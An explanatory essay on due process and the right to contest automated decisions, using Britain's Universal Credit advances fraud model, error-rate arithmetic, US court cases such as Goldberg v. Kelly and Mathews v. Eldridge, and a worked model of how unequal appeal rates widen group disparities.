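# Due Process and the Right to Contest Automated Decisions as a Requirement of Fair Machine Learning

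## What is an automated decision, and how can it be wrong?

An automated decision is a decision about a person that a computer system makes or materially shapes. Banks use such systems to judge loan applications, employers to sort job candidates, and public bodies to calculate benefits or choose which claims to check for fraud. An adverse decision denies, ends or reduces something for a person, or marks the person for a penalty or an investigation. Some adverse decisions are wrong, whether a computer or an official made them. The traditional legal safeguard is due process, which requires the institution to give the person notice, reasons, a hearing and an impartial decision-maker. Machine learning builds programs that work out their rules from past examples, and research on making it fair has mostly examined whether a program errs more often about some groups than about others. The two concerns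 together cover who bears the errors of automated decisions and who can get them corrected.

### One claim, from data entry to appeal

One example comes from Universal Credit, Britain's main benefit for people of working age. A new claimant who cannot wait for the first payment can ask for an advance of up to the estimated amount of that payment. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) paid 1.4 million advances in 2024/25, worth £0.8 billion. It uses a machine-learning model to screen the requests for fraud. The model dates from 2021 and was still in use in April 2026, as Trendall reported in *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (2026). DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a public transparency record from December 2025, describes how the model works.

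When a claimant asks for an advance, the Universal Credit system passes the details of her claim to the model in real time. The facts that the model uses are called its features. DWP trained the model on past requests with known outcomes. For each new request, the model produces a score, which is the probability that the request is fraudulent.

In *Aequitas*, which presents a toolkit for checking such systems for bias, Saleiro, Kuester and colleagues (2018) distinguish the score, between 0 and 1, from the yes-or-no decision that someone derives from it and from the true outcome. Turning a score into a decision requires a threshold. An agency can fix one in advance, or it can rank all cases and act on the top k, where k is the number its staff have time for. With a ranking, the cut-off depends on the other cases, so the same claimant might escape a check one week and get one the next. Freiesleben,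 Meding and König argue in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) that choosing the threshold is an ethical decision because it settles how much risk of a wrong decision the institution will accept. DWP's record gives no figure for its threshold.

If the claimant's score is high, her request goes to a DWP employee, who looks at all the available information and approves or declines the request. The employee sees no risk rating and isn't told that a model made the referral. DWP also mixes in a control group of other requests to guard against bias among its staff. The median flagged request that staff approve is paid a day later than one that goes straight through. DWP told Parliament in December 2025 that staff had declined around 7,000 requests over three years.

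Because a person takes the final step, DWP maintains that there is "no automated decision making" here. On the definition above, there is. The model declines nobody, but it chooses whose request gets a hard look, and marking someone for investigation is already an adverse decision. Landau, Dempsey and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Machine*, a set of recommendations that came out of a workshop on government AI, ask for particular care with systems that work in the background like this. People who cannot discern whether technology affected them have no starting point for contesting what it did. (Statutes draw the line around "automated" in different places, with large consequences for who has rights.)

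The last two stages are notice, which tells a person the outcome and the reasons for it, and appeal. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a fairness assessment of the same model, reports that the department tells all claimants in its privacy policy that it may process their data with artificial intelligence. But the employee who declines a request cannot tell the claimant that a model flagged it, because the employee does not know. Claimants can appeal payment decisions in the ordinary way, but there is no separate process for the model. An appeal will therefore be about the claimant's circumstances and is unlikely to address why she came under scrutiny.

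### Counting the errors

Comparing each decision with the truth gives four possible results. The invented figures below cover 10,000 benefit requests, of which 200 are fraudulent.

| | Request is fraudulent | Request is honest |
|---|---|---|
| Model flags it | 150 true positives | 350 false positives |
| Model does not flag it | 50 false negatives | 9,450 true negatives |

The false positive rate is the share of honest requests that the model flags, here 350 out of 9,800, or about 3.6%. The false negative rate is the share of fraudulent requests that it misses, here 50 out of 200, or 25%. In this example, false positives hurt claimants and false negatives cost the agency money.

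In lending, by contrast, the people with a grievance are the false negatives, if "positive" means that the applicant would repay. If 800 of 1,000 loan applicants would repay and the bank refuses 80 of those 800, its false negative rate is 10%. As a rule of thumb, Saleiro and colleagues suggest looking at false positives where an intervention is punitive, such as a housing inspection that can end in a fine, and at false negatives where it is assistive, such as help for people at risk of homelessness. *Bring Your Own Prompts* (2024) applies the same rule to large language models.

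The rule helps, but the labels depend on what the model predicts. If the bank's model predicts default instead of repayment, "positive" means "will default", and refusing a good borrower becomes a false positive, although nothing has changed for the borrower. Using one name for both settings is easier. The wrong adverse decision rate is the share who got an adverse decision among the people who should have had a favourable one. It is 3.6% in the fraud check example and 10% in the loan example.

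An error rate's denominator matters as much as its name. In the fraud example, 350 of the 500 flags (70%) are wrong, even though the model judges 96% of all requests correctly and wrongly flags fewer than one in 25 honest claimants. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) makes the same distinction between the proportion of people in jail who are innocent and the proportion of innocent people who are in jail. Institutions often publish only one of the two kinds of rate.

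For example, DWP's assessment gives the relative rates at which claimants in each group are flagged and at which staff confirm those flags. Neither is a wrong adverse decision rate, but together they allow a rough inference. Non-UK nationals were 2.27 times as likely as UK nationals to be flagged, and their flags were right about equally often (0.97 times as often, a difference that chance could explain). They must therefore have received roughly twice as many wrong flags per head, or more. Most requests in both groups are presumably honest, since DWP puts fraud and error at no more than £60 million of the £0.8 billion. An honest non-UK national therefore probably ran more than double the risk of a wrongful flag that an honest UK national did.

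That inference assumes the staff's decisions are correct, but staff make mistakes too. In lending, the correct decision is even harder to establish, because nobody finds out whether a refused applicant would have repaid. DWP sends a random sample of low-risk requests to its staff to look for fraud that the model missed. To measure its wrongful refusals in the same way, a bank would have to lend to some of the people it meant to turn down.

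### Where the errors come from, and who can see them

Landau and colleagues list five sources of error, which vary widely in how visible they are to the person the decision affects.

Wrong personal data is the most familiar kind of error. Freiesleben and colleagues mention an employment status that has since changed, duplicate entries in a credit history, and a court record that belongs to someone else with the same name. A person can recognise such a mistake at a glance, but only if she sees the record, and she usually knows only the parts she entered herself. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) imagine a bank that refuses a mortgage to Aisha, a first-time buyer, because its system overstates her debt-to-income ratio. If the bank tells her that a ratio below a stated level would have secured the mortgage, she can calculate her own ratio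 and see that something is wrong. If the bank mentions a different factor, she won't discover the error. Huang and Grote think it would be much simpler for the bank to show her its record and ask whether it is correct.

Automated decisions can also be wrong because programmers have coded rules contrary to the law or policy, which can happen without any machine learning. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter in the textbook on fair machine learning by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, describes programmers who mistranslate a policy, and others who find the policy vague and settle its meaning themselves. Software can also lack a place to record a relevant fact. In one system for allocating carers to people with illnesses, an assessor entered that a person had no foot problems because the person was an amputee. Anyone shown that form would see the problem, but to catch a wrong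 formula, a claimant would need to know the regulation and redo the calculation. An adviser who handles many cases has a better chance, because software repeats the same mistake for everyone in the same position. Ordinary bugs are another error of this kind. Over some twenty years, British courts convicted hundreds of postmasters of theft or fraud on the basis of flawed software.

Biased or unsuitable training data is very hard to detect from a single case. The textbook chapter describes a healthcare programme whose developers used the cost of a patient's care as a stand-in for medical need. Black patients tended to cost less than equally ill patients of other groups, so the algorithm underestimated how much they would gain from extra care. A patient who missed out could have read her whole file and found every number in it correct. Only a comparison between groups exposes this kind of fault.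 The DWP assessment found a similar pattern by age. Claimants aged 55 to 65 were 2.8 times as likely to be flagged as those aged 35 to 44, and their flags were right only 0.58 times as often. The department said it would retrain the model. Age was the only legally protected characteristic it could test, because too few flagged claimants had answered its optional equality questions.

A person who works with the system can also misread its output. The claimant can't distinguish this from a mistake by the model without both the output and the reviewer's notes. Reviewers can also leave a real error uncorrected. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates a language model that checks American food-benefit files before payment. The simulation assumes that the model catches 80% of detectable errors, that one flag in five is false, and that reviewers correct 80% of the real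 errors they look at. Under these assumptions, 64% of detectable errors get fixed (80% of 80%). Nobody measured these rates, but they show how losses add up when each step is imperfect.

Some errors would remain even if everybody did everything correctly. Freiesleben and colleagues describe a young borrower with a high salary and little debt who will very probably repay but could still lose her job and default. Other applicants look risky on paper but would have repaid in full. More information reduces these errors only up to a point. The textbook chapter puts typical deployed models, such as those used in child-protection screening, at 0.7 to 0.8 on a scale where 0.5 is a coin toss and 1 is perfect. At that level, screening still makes wrong predictions about many families.

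We can measure how often a system makes such errors only by counting them over many cases, but a person may know that the decision about her is wrong without knowing why. A student whom a detector falsely accuses of cheating knows that she wrote the essay and may have the drafts to prove it. An honest benefits claimant is in much the same position. A refused borrower is in a worse position because she cannot prove that she would have repaid a loan she never received.

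### Contestability, recourse and challenges to the whole system

A person who receives an adverse decision might want contestability or recourse. Contestability is the practical ability to challenge a past decision and have it reversed if it is wrong. Recourse is the ability to obtain a better decision in future by changing one's circumstances, taking the past decision as correct. *A survey of algorithmic recourse* (2020) collects definitions of recourse, including the ability to obtain a desired outcome "from a fixed model", which means that the person has to change. An employer offers recourse when it tells a rejected applicant that one more internship would have got her an interview.

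The same information can serve as advice or as grounds for a complaint. If the bank tells Aisha that she needs a lower debt-to-income ratio, that is useful advice as long as its record is accurate. If the record is wrong, the statement is evidence against the refusal. She may spend months trying to fix a problem that exists only in the bank's database if she mistakes it for advice. More often, different facts are useful for each purpose. Huang and Grote note that advice has to concern something a person can change, whereas grounds for a complaint often concern something she cannot. "If you were white, you would have been offered an interview" is useless as advice but a very strong ground for complaint. The institution loses little by giving advice, but it may prefer that nobody discovers its mistakes.

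Researchers disagree about how much contestability should include. *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) treats it as broader than recourse or explanation, because a person also needs a way to lodge a challenge and a process for reviewing it. By that standard, one of DWP's safeguards looks weak. The department points out that a claimant whose request it declines may make another. But a second request does not reverse the first refusal, and if a wrong entry caused that refusal and nobody has corrected it, the model will receive the same entry again.

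Contestability and recourse both concern a decision about one person, whereas a systemic challenge concerns whether an institution should use the system at all, or in its present form. Huang and Grote distinguish systemic challenges from contestability partly because the evidence for them is the model's overall track record, which laypeople cannot be expected to evaluate. They also put the burden of proof on the developers and the institution, while in an individual challenge the affected person has to find the error. The two kinds of challenge can have different outcomes, because a model can wrong a particular applicant even if it performs equally well for every group, and it can harm a group overall without harming every member.

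The right way to challenge a decision depends on the source of the error. Correcting a misrecorded income may be enough to resolve a single case. But when a rule is miscoded, a successful appeal fixes only one decision, and the rule still applies to everyone else unless someone at the agency notices why the appeal succeeded. Landau and colleagues therefore want agencies to monitor the number and nature of individual challenges, since a high rate may indicate a fault in the system. They also want agencies to give public notice before adopting a system, so that people can challenge the system as a whole before it harms large numbers of people.

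*Inside Amsterdam's 'Responsible' Algorithm* (Rainforest Journalism Fund, 2025) describes how the city developed an algorithm to detect welfare fraud and revised it after tests showed biased results. Some biases remained in a live pilot, including one against women, and the city scrapped the system. A woman whose claim the algorithm wrongly flagged could have disputed that result, but she could not have found the bias from her own file.

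## What does due process require when a machine decides?

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the federal government to take a person's life, liberty or property without due process, and the Fourteenth Amendment places the same limit on the states. Neither lists the procedures a government must follow. The Supreme Court worked out most of the modern rules in two benefits cases of the 1970s, when caseworkers made the decisions on paper, and judges now have to apply those rules to software.

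### A hearing fitted to the person

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) concerned welfare payments in New York City. If a caseworker and a supervisor thought that a recipient no longer qualified, they sent a letter with their reasons. The recipient had seven days to ask a more senior official to review the file and could send in a written statement, but not appear in person. If the official agreed with the caseworker, the payments stopped at once, and a full hearing came only afterwards. One plaintiff, Juan DeJesus, lost his payments because he refused counselling for drug addiction, although he maintained that he did not use drugs.

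The Court held that welfare recipients must get a hearing before their benefits are cut off. Someone who loses welfare by mistake has nothing to live on while she waits, and the daily search for food and rent leaves her less able to fight the decision. The hearing could be informal, but the recipient had to receive timely notice with detailed reasons and be allowed to speak, present evidence, question opposing witnesses, and bring a lawyer if she could get one. The decision-maker had to be impartial, rely only on the rules and the evidence from the hearing, and explain the result.

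New York already allowed written objections, but the U.S. Supreme Court held that these were not enough because the opportunity to be heard must be "tailored to the capacities and circumstances of those who ...". Most recipients lacked the education to write effectively and could not get professional help. In a footnote, the Court quoted the observation that few dependent people have the security, awareness, tenacity and ability to pursue an appeal. Still, it did not require the state to pay for a lawyer, so a recipient who couldn't find one had to manage alone.

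Justice Black dissented. He found it hard to believe that a promise of charity was the recipient's property. He also objected that the majority had simply weighed one interest against another, and wrote that nothing in the opinion indicated how the Court would weigh them in the future.

### The three factors

Six years later, the U.S. Supreme Court reached a different balance in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). Eldridge, a worker with chronic anxiety, a back condition and diabetes, received Social Security disability benefits. A state agency sent him a questionnaire, obtained reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant, and told him that it thought his disability had ended. Eldridge disagreed in writing, but the agency stopped his benefits. He could have had an oral hearing later, but claimants then waited more than a year for a decision after their benefits stopped.

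The Court set out three factors for judging whether a procedure is good enough:

1. the private interest that the government's action will affect;
2. the risk of a wrongful deprivation under the existing procedure, and the probable value of additional safeguards;
3. the government's interest, including the money and administrative work that the safeguards would take.

Eldridge lost on all three factors. Disability benefits do not depend on financial need, so the majority assumed he was probably less desperate than a welfare recipient. The main evidence was medical, and doctors can put their findings in writing. The agency had also offered his representative full access to the file before the cut. Hearings on demand would cost money, and almost everyone would ask for one if payments continued in the meantime. The majority warned that the cost of protecting undeserving claimants might "come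 out of the pockets of the deserving". Justice Brennan, who had written *Goldberg*, dissented, calling the assumption about need speculative. The Eldridges had lost their home to foreclosure and their furniture to repossession, and the whole family was sleeping in one bed.

The parties also disagreed about how often the agency was wrong. Supporters of Eldridge pointed out that claimants whose cases reached a hearing won 58.6% of the time. The government preferred 3.3%, the share of all adverse decisions that officials reversed at that stage. Including earlier reversals raised the share to 12.2%. The U.S. Supreme Court thought the broader figures more relevant but gave none of them much weight, partly because claimants could submit new evidence on appeal. A reversal therefore did not prove that the first decision had been wrong on the evidence at the time. But wrong decisions that nobody appealed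 count as correct in the low figures, and the Court had observed in *Goldberg* that few dependent people are in a position to appeal.

### The factors applied to an automated cut

Suppose a state uses software to recheck families on a means-tested benefit, and the software ends payments to 5,000 of them. Each family gets a letter with a one-line reason and may object in writing. One family demands an oral hearing before the cut takes effect. (The figures here and below are invented.)

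The family has a strong private interest because the benefit depends on need, as in *Goldberg*. The likely length of a wrongful cut also counts under *Mathews*, and 5,000 simultaneous cuts could create a long queue for appeals.

The second factor depends on what the program has to decide. Adding up payslips resembles the documentary question in *Mathews*, but deciding whether two adults live as a couple may depend on whom the official believes. If 200 of the 5,000 cuts are wrong, each wrong cut does $3,000 of harm before an ordinary appeal corrects it, and an oral hearing would catch half of them, then the expected benefit of a hearing is 4% × 50% × $3,000, or $60 per family.

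If a hearing costs the state $300, the third factor outweighs the second even before counting the payments to ineligible families while they wait. No court calculates this literally, but the example shows what a lawyer has to argue about. In *Mathews* the Court denied that financial cost alone could decide the case, and a family that would go hungry might well win despite the arithmetic.

*Mathews* also shows why a difference between groups is hard to raise in a due process challenge. The Court acknowledged that a few disability claims turn on a witness's honesty, but reasoned that the government may design one procedure for the typical claim. It wrote that procedural rules depend on the risk of error "as applied to the generality of cases, not the rare exceptions".

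Now suppose that the software mishandles irregular wages. Of the 5,000 families, 500 have such wages, and they account for 150 of the 200 wrong cuts. In this group 30% of cuts are wrong, against about 1% for everyone else. A hearing is worth $450 on average to each of these families, which is more than it costs. But a court that considers only the average of $60 across the whole programme will refuse them the hearing. The same reasoning applies if the 500 share a language, a disability or a race.

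A family also can't establish the 30% figure from its own file, and even if it could, the Court in *Mathews* was sceptical of "bare statistics" about error. A lawyer could still answer that the Court never fixed which cases make up the generality. In *Goldberg* it designed the hearing around what welfare recipients as a class could and couldn't do, and the majority in *Mathews* repeated the phrase about capacities and circumstances. If 500 families have a distinct problem, a judge could treat them as the relevant class, though the doctrine doesn't require it.

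### What automation breaks

Citron's *Technological Due Process* (2008) is the most influential account of how computers disrupt this scheme. It starts from the division in American administrative law between making rules and deciding individual cases. An agency must usually publish a general rule and take public comments on it, but when it decides about one person, it owes that person notice and a hearing. Software does both jobs at once, often with neither set of protections, because programmers can change a policy unnoticed when they translate it into code.

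Citron's main example is Colorado's benefits system. Between September 2004 and April 2007, programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules into it. One rule denied Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, to patients with breast or cervical cancer because of income and asset limits that no law authorised. That rule took about two years to correct. The system made hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions and calculations, even though eligibility workers reviewed and finalised its results. The evidence is strong because Citron took the incorrect rules from the state's own records of correcting them.

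She argued that the individual protections fail as well. Colorado's system kept no record of which rules it had applied in a case, so the agency could not give proper reasons. A hearing might not help, because people tend to trust a computer's answer over contrary evidence, which psychologists call automation bias. The law disqualifies a hearing officer who has a personal stake in a case, but not one who trusts the computer too much. This part of the argument is more tentative, because the studies she relied on concerned operators of automated systems, such as aircraft crews, and not hearing officers.

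Citron also pointed out that courts using the *Mathews* factors were likely to weigh the full cost of a safeguard against its benefit to a single claimant. A claimant might need an expert to read the code and explain why it went wrong. The expert's fee will look absurdly large in one case, but once programmers fix the fault, everyone who comes after benefits at almost no extra cost.

Her point can be put in one line of algebra. Let N be the number of cases, p the reduction in the chance of a wrongful cut, L the loss from each wrongful cut, F the one-off cost of a safeguard and c its cost per case. The safeguard is worth having if

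N × p × L > F + N × c.

For oral hearings, F is close to zero, so N cancels out and the size of the programme makes no difference. For an examination of the code, c is close to zero and the condition becomes p × L > F / N, which is easier to meet as N grows. In the example above, an expert who charged $60,000 and found the fault with irregular wages would prevent 150 wrongful cuts. The benefit would be $90 per case and the cost $12. The "generality of cases" passage helps the claimant here because it directs the court to consider all the decisions together.

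This works best for miscoded rules, which were the problem in Colorado. If a statistical model is wrong about some people because their circumstances are hard to predict, no expert can remove those errors once and for all.

An agency might object that a programming mistake is an accident, and that the proper remedy is a suit for damages. In *Parratt v. Taylor* (1981), the Supreme Court rejected a due process claim from a prisoner whose mail-order goods were lost through the guards' negligence, because a state cannot hold a hearing before a loss it cannot foresee. Citron replied that an agency can provide a procedure before the harm occurs, because programming mistakes happen often enough to be expected and the agency controls the system.

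Citron's proposals cover both halves of administrative law. For individuals, she proposed that systems keep an audit trail, a record of the facts and rules behind each step of a decision. Agencies would train hearing officers about automation bias and require them to explain in detail any reliance on the computer. For the rules, she proposed that vendors publish their source code and that agencies test each system on hypothetical cases written by independent policy experts, before launch and after every policy change. She also wanted review boards through which the public could comment on a system's design, and she opposed automating any decision that calls for discretion.

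Most of this still makes sense for machine learning, but the audit trail is less useful. A benefits program can print the rule that a claimant failed to meet, whereas a trained model can print the facts it used and the score it produced, neither of which is a reason that the claimant could check against the regulations.

### What the courts have done

In Idaho, the Department of Health and Welfare used a formula to set individual budgets for the care of adults with developmental disabilities. After the department changed its method in 2011, many budgets fell sharply. It at first refused to reveal how the formula worked, calling it a trade secret. The lawsuit, *K.W. v. Armstrong*, revealed that the state had discarded about two-thirds of the records it collected to build the formula because the data were poor. In 2016 a federal judge held that the budgets were unreliable enough to violate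 due process, and that the appeals process the department relied on in its defence was inadequate too. He ordered the state to repair the formula and test it regularly, improve its notices, and make sure that participants had a suitable representative to help them appeal. The last order goes further than *Goldberg*, where recipients had to find their own help. The case also shows a judge taking the capacities of a particular group seriously, though here the whole programme served that group.

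The litigation over home care in Arkansas ended differently. Until 2016, nurses assessed people with disabilities and used their judgement to decide how many hours of help each should get. The state then gave that decision to an algorithm. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, went from 56 hours a week to 32. A federal judge found that the state's notices did not properly explain the cuts. The decisive ruling came from a state court in 2018 and rested on the other half of Citron's scheme. The agency had adopted the algorithm without giving the public adequate notice and a chance to comment, so the judge barred its use, and the state later replaced it. The litigation also revealed that the software had miscalculated the hours of people with cerebral palsy, an error recipients could not have discovered from their notices.

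In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), teachers challenged scores that could be used to dismiss them. A private company, SAS, calculated from pupils' test results how much each teacher had contributed to their progress. SAS kept its method secret, and even the district could not check the scores. The district accepted that errors could occur but would not promptly correct one, because each teacher's score depended on the others and a correction would mean recalculating them all. The judge rejected the teachers' argument that the scores were irrational, but allowed their due process claim to go to trial because they had no meaningful way to verify their scores. He did not think they were entitled to SAS's secrets, and said the remedy was to stop the district from basing dismissals on a secret method. The district settled on roughly those terms, agreeing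 not to dismiss teachers based on scores they could not verify.

Eric Loomis had less success challenging the use of a risk score in his sentencing. A Wisconsin judge sentenced him to six years in prison after seeing a report from COMPAS, a commercial program that rated him a high risk for reoffending. Loomis argued that he could not test the accuracy of a secret formula. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence because he could check the answers and public records that went into the score, and because the judge had other grounds for the decision. For future cases, the court ruled that a score may not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. It also required reports to carry written warnings, including one about studies that questioned whether COMPAS classifies too many minority offenders as high risk.

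The reasoning in *Loomis* is hard to reconcile with the Houston case. Defendants who check their own answers can find wrong personal data, but not a wrong weight or a fault in the calculation, the errors that worried the judge in Houston. The best defence of the difference is that a sentencing judge can disregard a score, whereas in Houston a dismissal could rest on one. That defence assumes judges do disregard scores that seem wrong, and the *Loomis* court had no evidence of how often they do. A written warning is also a weak remedy if automation bias is as common as Citron feared.

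The largest recent ruling is *A.M.C. v. Smith*, which concerned TennCare, Tennessee's Medicaid programme. In August 2024, after a trial and more than four years of litigation by affected families, a federal judge found that the state had violated the Medicaid statute, disability law and the Due Process Clause by the way it ended people's coverage through a new computerised eligibility system. He wrote that keeping coverage should not take "luck, perseverance, and zealous lawyering".

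In these cases, governments did badly when they couldn't explain their own system. The cases offer much less support to a claimant who can show only that a system is wrong more often about people like her. The Idaho ruling comes closest to treating an inaccurate formula as a constitutional violation in itself, and the plaintiffs had to sue to get the records that proved the formula was inaccurate.

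### Private decisions and unprotected interests

A public authority made the decision in each of these cases. The Due Process Clauses restrain only governments, so a teacher at a private school with the same secret score would have had no constitutional claim. A government that buys its software is still bound by due process, as in the Houston case, but the vendor owes the affected person nothing under the Constitution. Banks, landlords and private employers owe only what a statute or a contract requires.

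Crawford and Schultz (2014), in *Big Data and Due Process*, proposed extending similar duties to private firms. They started from a weakness in privacy law, which mostly regulates the collection and disclosure of personal data. Target predicted from purchases which of its customers were pregnant. It had never collected that fact, so the usual duties of notice and consent did not apply. There was also no obvious moment to ask for consent, since a customer buying vitamins could not know which purchase would trigger the prediction. Crawford and Schultz called the result a predictive privacy harm. It can occur whether the prediction is right or wrong, and the person may never notice it. If a lender uses predicted credit scores to decide who sees its advertisements, the people it excludes won't know there was an offer.

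Their remedy, which they called procedural data due process, would apply when a firm uses data to judge someone. The person would receive notice of the decision, see the data behind it and be able to dispute it before a neutral arbiter. More serious decisions would carry more protection, with medical predictions near the top of the scale and advertising near the bottom. This works well for a refused loan or job but less well for their own example of the unseen advertisement, because a firm that shows different offers to millions of people makes no single decision that would naturally prompt a notice.

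In *The Scored Society*, Citron and Pasquale (2014) made a related case about private scoring. Even in credit, which is regulated, they found that the law focused on the borrower's history and not on how a company turns that history into a score. They wanted individuals to be able to challenge decisions based on scores that misclassify them, and regulators to test the scoring systems directly, which would reveal faults that individuals cannot see. Both proposals need legislation because courts cannot apply the Due Process Clause to a bank.

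The second limit is that due process protects only life, liberty and property. The Supreme Court has read "property" to include benefits that a statute entitles a person to, which is why welfare recipients could sue in *Goldberg*. An applicant has a weaker claim than someone already receiving payments, although Citron cites a 2004 appeals court ruling that protected people who had applied for Medicaid. Damage to reputation isn't enough without some further loss of liberty or property.

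Many automated decisions fall outside these categories. If an American agency used a model like DWP's to select benefit requests for a fraud check, an honest claimant whose money arrived a day late would struggle to show that the state had deprived her of anything. She would have a better argument if staff then refused her request. But, as in Britain, a challenge to the refusal might never lead to a review of the model.

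### Is a hearing worth having if it changes nothing?

Under the *Mathews* factors, procedure is mainly a way to avoid mistakes. Richard Posner, a judge and a leading figure in the economic analysis of law, reads the test as an instruction to minimise the combined cost of wrong decisions and the procedures that prevent them. On that view, if an algorithm makes fewer mistakes than a hearing officer, a hearing that corrects nothing wastes money.

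Many lawyers think that this leaves something out. They argue that a person who can hear and answer the case against her takes part in a decision about her own life, whereas if she gets only a result, officials are managing her, even if the result is correct. They often quote *Goldberg*, where the Court spoke of the nation's commitment to "the dignity and well-being of all persons within its borders", but the immediate subject of that passage is the purpose of welfare, and the Court went on to argue that hearings keep payments going to people who are eligible. The legal scholar Jerry Mashaw, whom Citron quotes, argues more directly that incomprehensible procedures take away people's ability to plan and to make informed choices about their situation. A mother who knows why her benefit is ending can look for work, move or appeal, so the knowledge is useful to her even if the decision is right.

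The obvious objection is cost. Hearings and benefits may come out of the same budget, and a family that loses $300 of food aid to pay for someone else's dignified but futile hearing also has a complaint. Dignity is also no guide to how much procedure is enough, since it could justify a ten-minute telephone call or a full trial. And a hearing before an officer who always upholds the computer's decision may be more insulting than no hearing.

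These objections are strong against requiring expensive hearings but weaker against requiring notice and reasons. Once a system keeps proper records, telling each person what it relied on adds little expense, and Mashaw's argument about planning supports doing so. The argument from dignity also bears on fairness between groups in a way the *Mathews* calculation does not. If being heard matters in itself, a procedure that only educated or well-advised people can use wrongs everyone else, even if the system's error rate is the same for both groups.

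## How do unequal errors and unequal ability to contest combine?

A right to appeal corrects errors only for the people who use it. If one group suffers more wrong decisions and also challenges a smaller share of them, appeals will widen the gap between the groups. The formula below shows by how much. It is an illustration derived from the definitions, not a published result, and the figures are invented.

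### The remaining error rate

For any group, let e be the wrong adverse decision rate. Let a be the filing rate, the share of people with a wrong adverse decision who challenge it, and let s be the reversal rate, the share of those challenged decisions that a reviewer overturns. Appeals correct a fraction a × s of the errors, so the remaining error rate is

e × (1 − a × s).

Suppose that two groups each contain 1,000 people who are entitled to a benefit.

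| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong adverse decisions | 100 (e = 10%) | 150 (e = 15%) |
| Challenged | 50 (a = 50%) | 30 (a = 20%) |
| Reversed | 40 (s = 80%) | 24 (s = 80%) |
| Errors remaining | 60 | 126 |

Group B starts with 1.5 times as many errors as group A and ends with 2.1 times as many. The reviewers treat both groups alike, so the whole increase comes from the difference in filing rates. If the system had made errors at the same 10% rate in both groups, 60 errors would remain in group A and 84 in group B, and a test of the system alone would have shown no disparity.

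Group B would get down to 60 errors only if its filing rate rose to 75%, compared with group A's 50%, and the extra appeals succeeded as often as the existing ones. If it only matched group A's filing rate, 90 errors would remain and the ratio would return to 1.5. Better reviewing would not close the gap. If reviewers reversed every wrong decision that reached them, 50 errors would remain in group A and 120 in group B. Both groups would be better off, but the ratio would rise to 2.4.

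Appeals can also narrow a gap, if a × s is higher in the group with more errors, or leave it almost unchanged. When Cook County, Illinois, adopted a machine-learning model to value homes for property tax, the over-assessment of cheaper homes in Chicago fell by about half. *Fairness Drift* (Liu, 2026) found nearly the same improvement in the values after appeals.

Most formal work on fairness considers only the first decision. Patty and Penn (2023), in *Algorithmic Fairness with Feedback*, study people who adapt their behaviour to the algorithm that will classify them. They call an algorithm envy-free if nobody, before being classified, would rather belong to the other group. For yes-or-no decisions, they prove that this is equivalent to equalized odds, the condition that false positive and false negative rates are the same for every group. The proof assumes that people value each outcome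 the same regardless of group. Adding appeals to their model, which has none, puts that assumption in doubt. In the example with equal 10% error rates, a wrongly refused person has a 60% chance of staying refused in group A and an 84% chance in group B. A wrongful refusal is therefore worse for members of group B, which gives them a reason to envy group A even though the algorithm satisfies equalized odds.

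### Why wronged people do not file

A person has to learn of the decision, understand it well enough to see that it may be wrong, and have the time, money and help to challenge it. The filing rate is the product of the shares who get through each step. If 80% of the wronged people in group B learn of the decision, half of those understand it, and half of those who understand it are able to challenge it, the filing rate is 80% × 50% × 50%, or 20%.

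Because the success rates at each step multiply, fixing only one step has a limited effect. Perfect notice would raise group B's filing rate only to 25%, and perfectly clear explanations only to 40%. To reach a filing rate of 75%, about 91% of the people who reach each step would have to get through it. Landau and colleagues make recommendations about every step. They want notices to state what a person must present to contest the decision, and they note that appealing can involve burdensome paperwork and time away from work or caring for relatives. Many people cannot pay a lawyer, and free legal services have little capacity.

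The economic case for appeals treats some of this cost as useful. Shavell (1995), in *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction*, argued that the losing party has information about whether the decision was a mistake. Letting that party decide whether to appeal uses the information cheaply, because the higher tribunal has to look at only some of the cases. Shavell stated the condition for this to work perfectly in his *Reply to a Comment on "The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction"* (1996). Let Rc be the return from appealing a wrong decision, Rn the return from appealing a right one, and c the cost of an appeal. Then only wronged people appeal if

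Rc > c > Rn.

If c is too low, a fee can restore the condition, and if c is too high, a subsidy can.

This remedy can fail when costs differ between groups. Suppose that a refused payment is worth $1,000, and that appeals succeed 80% of the time against wrong refusals and 10% of the time against right ones. Then Rc is $800 and Rn is $100. If an appeal costs group A $200 and group B $1,000, wronged people in group A appeal and nobody in group B does. Group B needs a subsidy of more than $200, but any flat subsidy above $100 also leads people in group A to appeal refusals that were right. One flat subsidy can satisfy the condition for both groups only if their costs differ by less than Rc − Rn, which is $700, and here they differ by $800. Otherwise the help has to be targeted at group B or remove whatever makes its appeals expensive, for instance by providing an interpreter. A small flat subsidy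 may even widen the gap. *To Give or Not to Give?* (2025), which simulates recourse rather than appeals, found that weak subsidies helped only people whose costs were already low, most of them in the advantaged group.

Shavell's condition also assumes that people know whether the decision was wrong. His original article treats imperfect information as a separate complication, but people who receive an unexplained score normally don't know whether it was wrong.

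Schwartz criticized the model in *A Comment on "The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction"*. If only wronged people appealed, a rational judge could infer from the appeal itself that the decision was wrong and reverse it without reading the file, and then everybody would appeal. Shavell replied that judges do not reason this way, and that the law teachers he asked thought it would be unseemly for a judge to cite the fact that someone appealed as a reason for reversal. A program that screens appeals is not bound by this convention, so its designers would have to prevent it from treating an appeal as evidence of error.

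### How the prospect of an appeal changes the first decision

So far e and a have been independent, but the cost of appealing can affect both. *The Appeals Process and Adjudicator Incentives* (Shavell, 2006) models an adjudicator who gains by departing from the correct decision and can foresee when a litigant will appeal. The adjudicator departs only as far as the cost of an appeal allows. If appeals always succeeded, an office that wanted to save money could underpay people in group A by up to $200 and people in group B by up to $1,000 without provoking an appeal. An agency using a statistical model could produce the same pattern by adjusting its threshold until the number of complaints becomes tolerable, even though the model doesn't calculate who will appeal.

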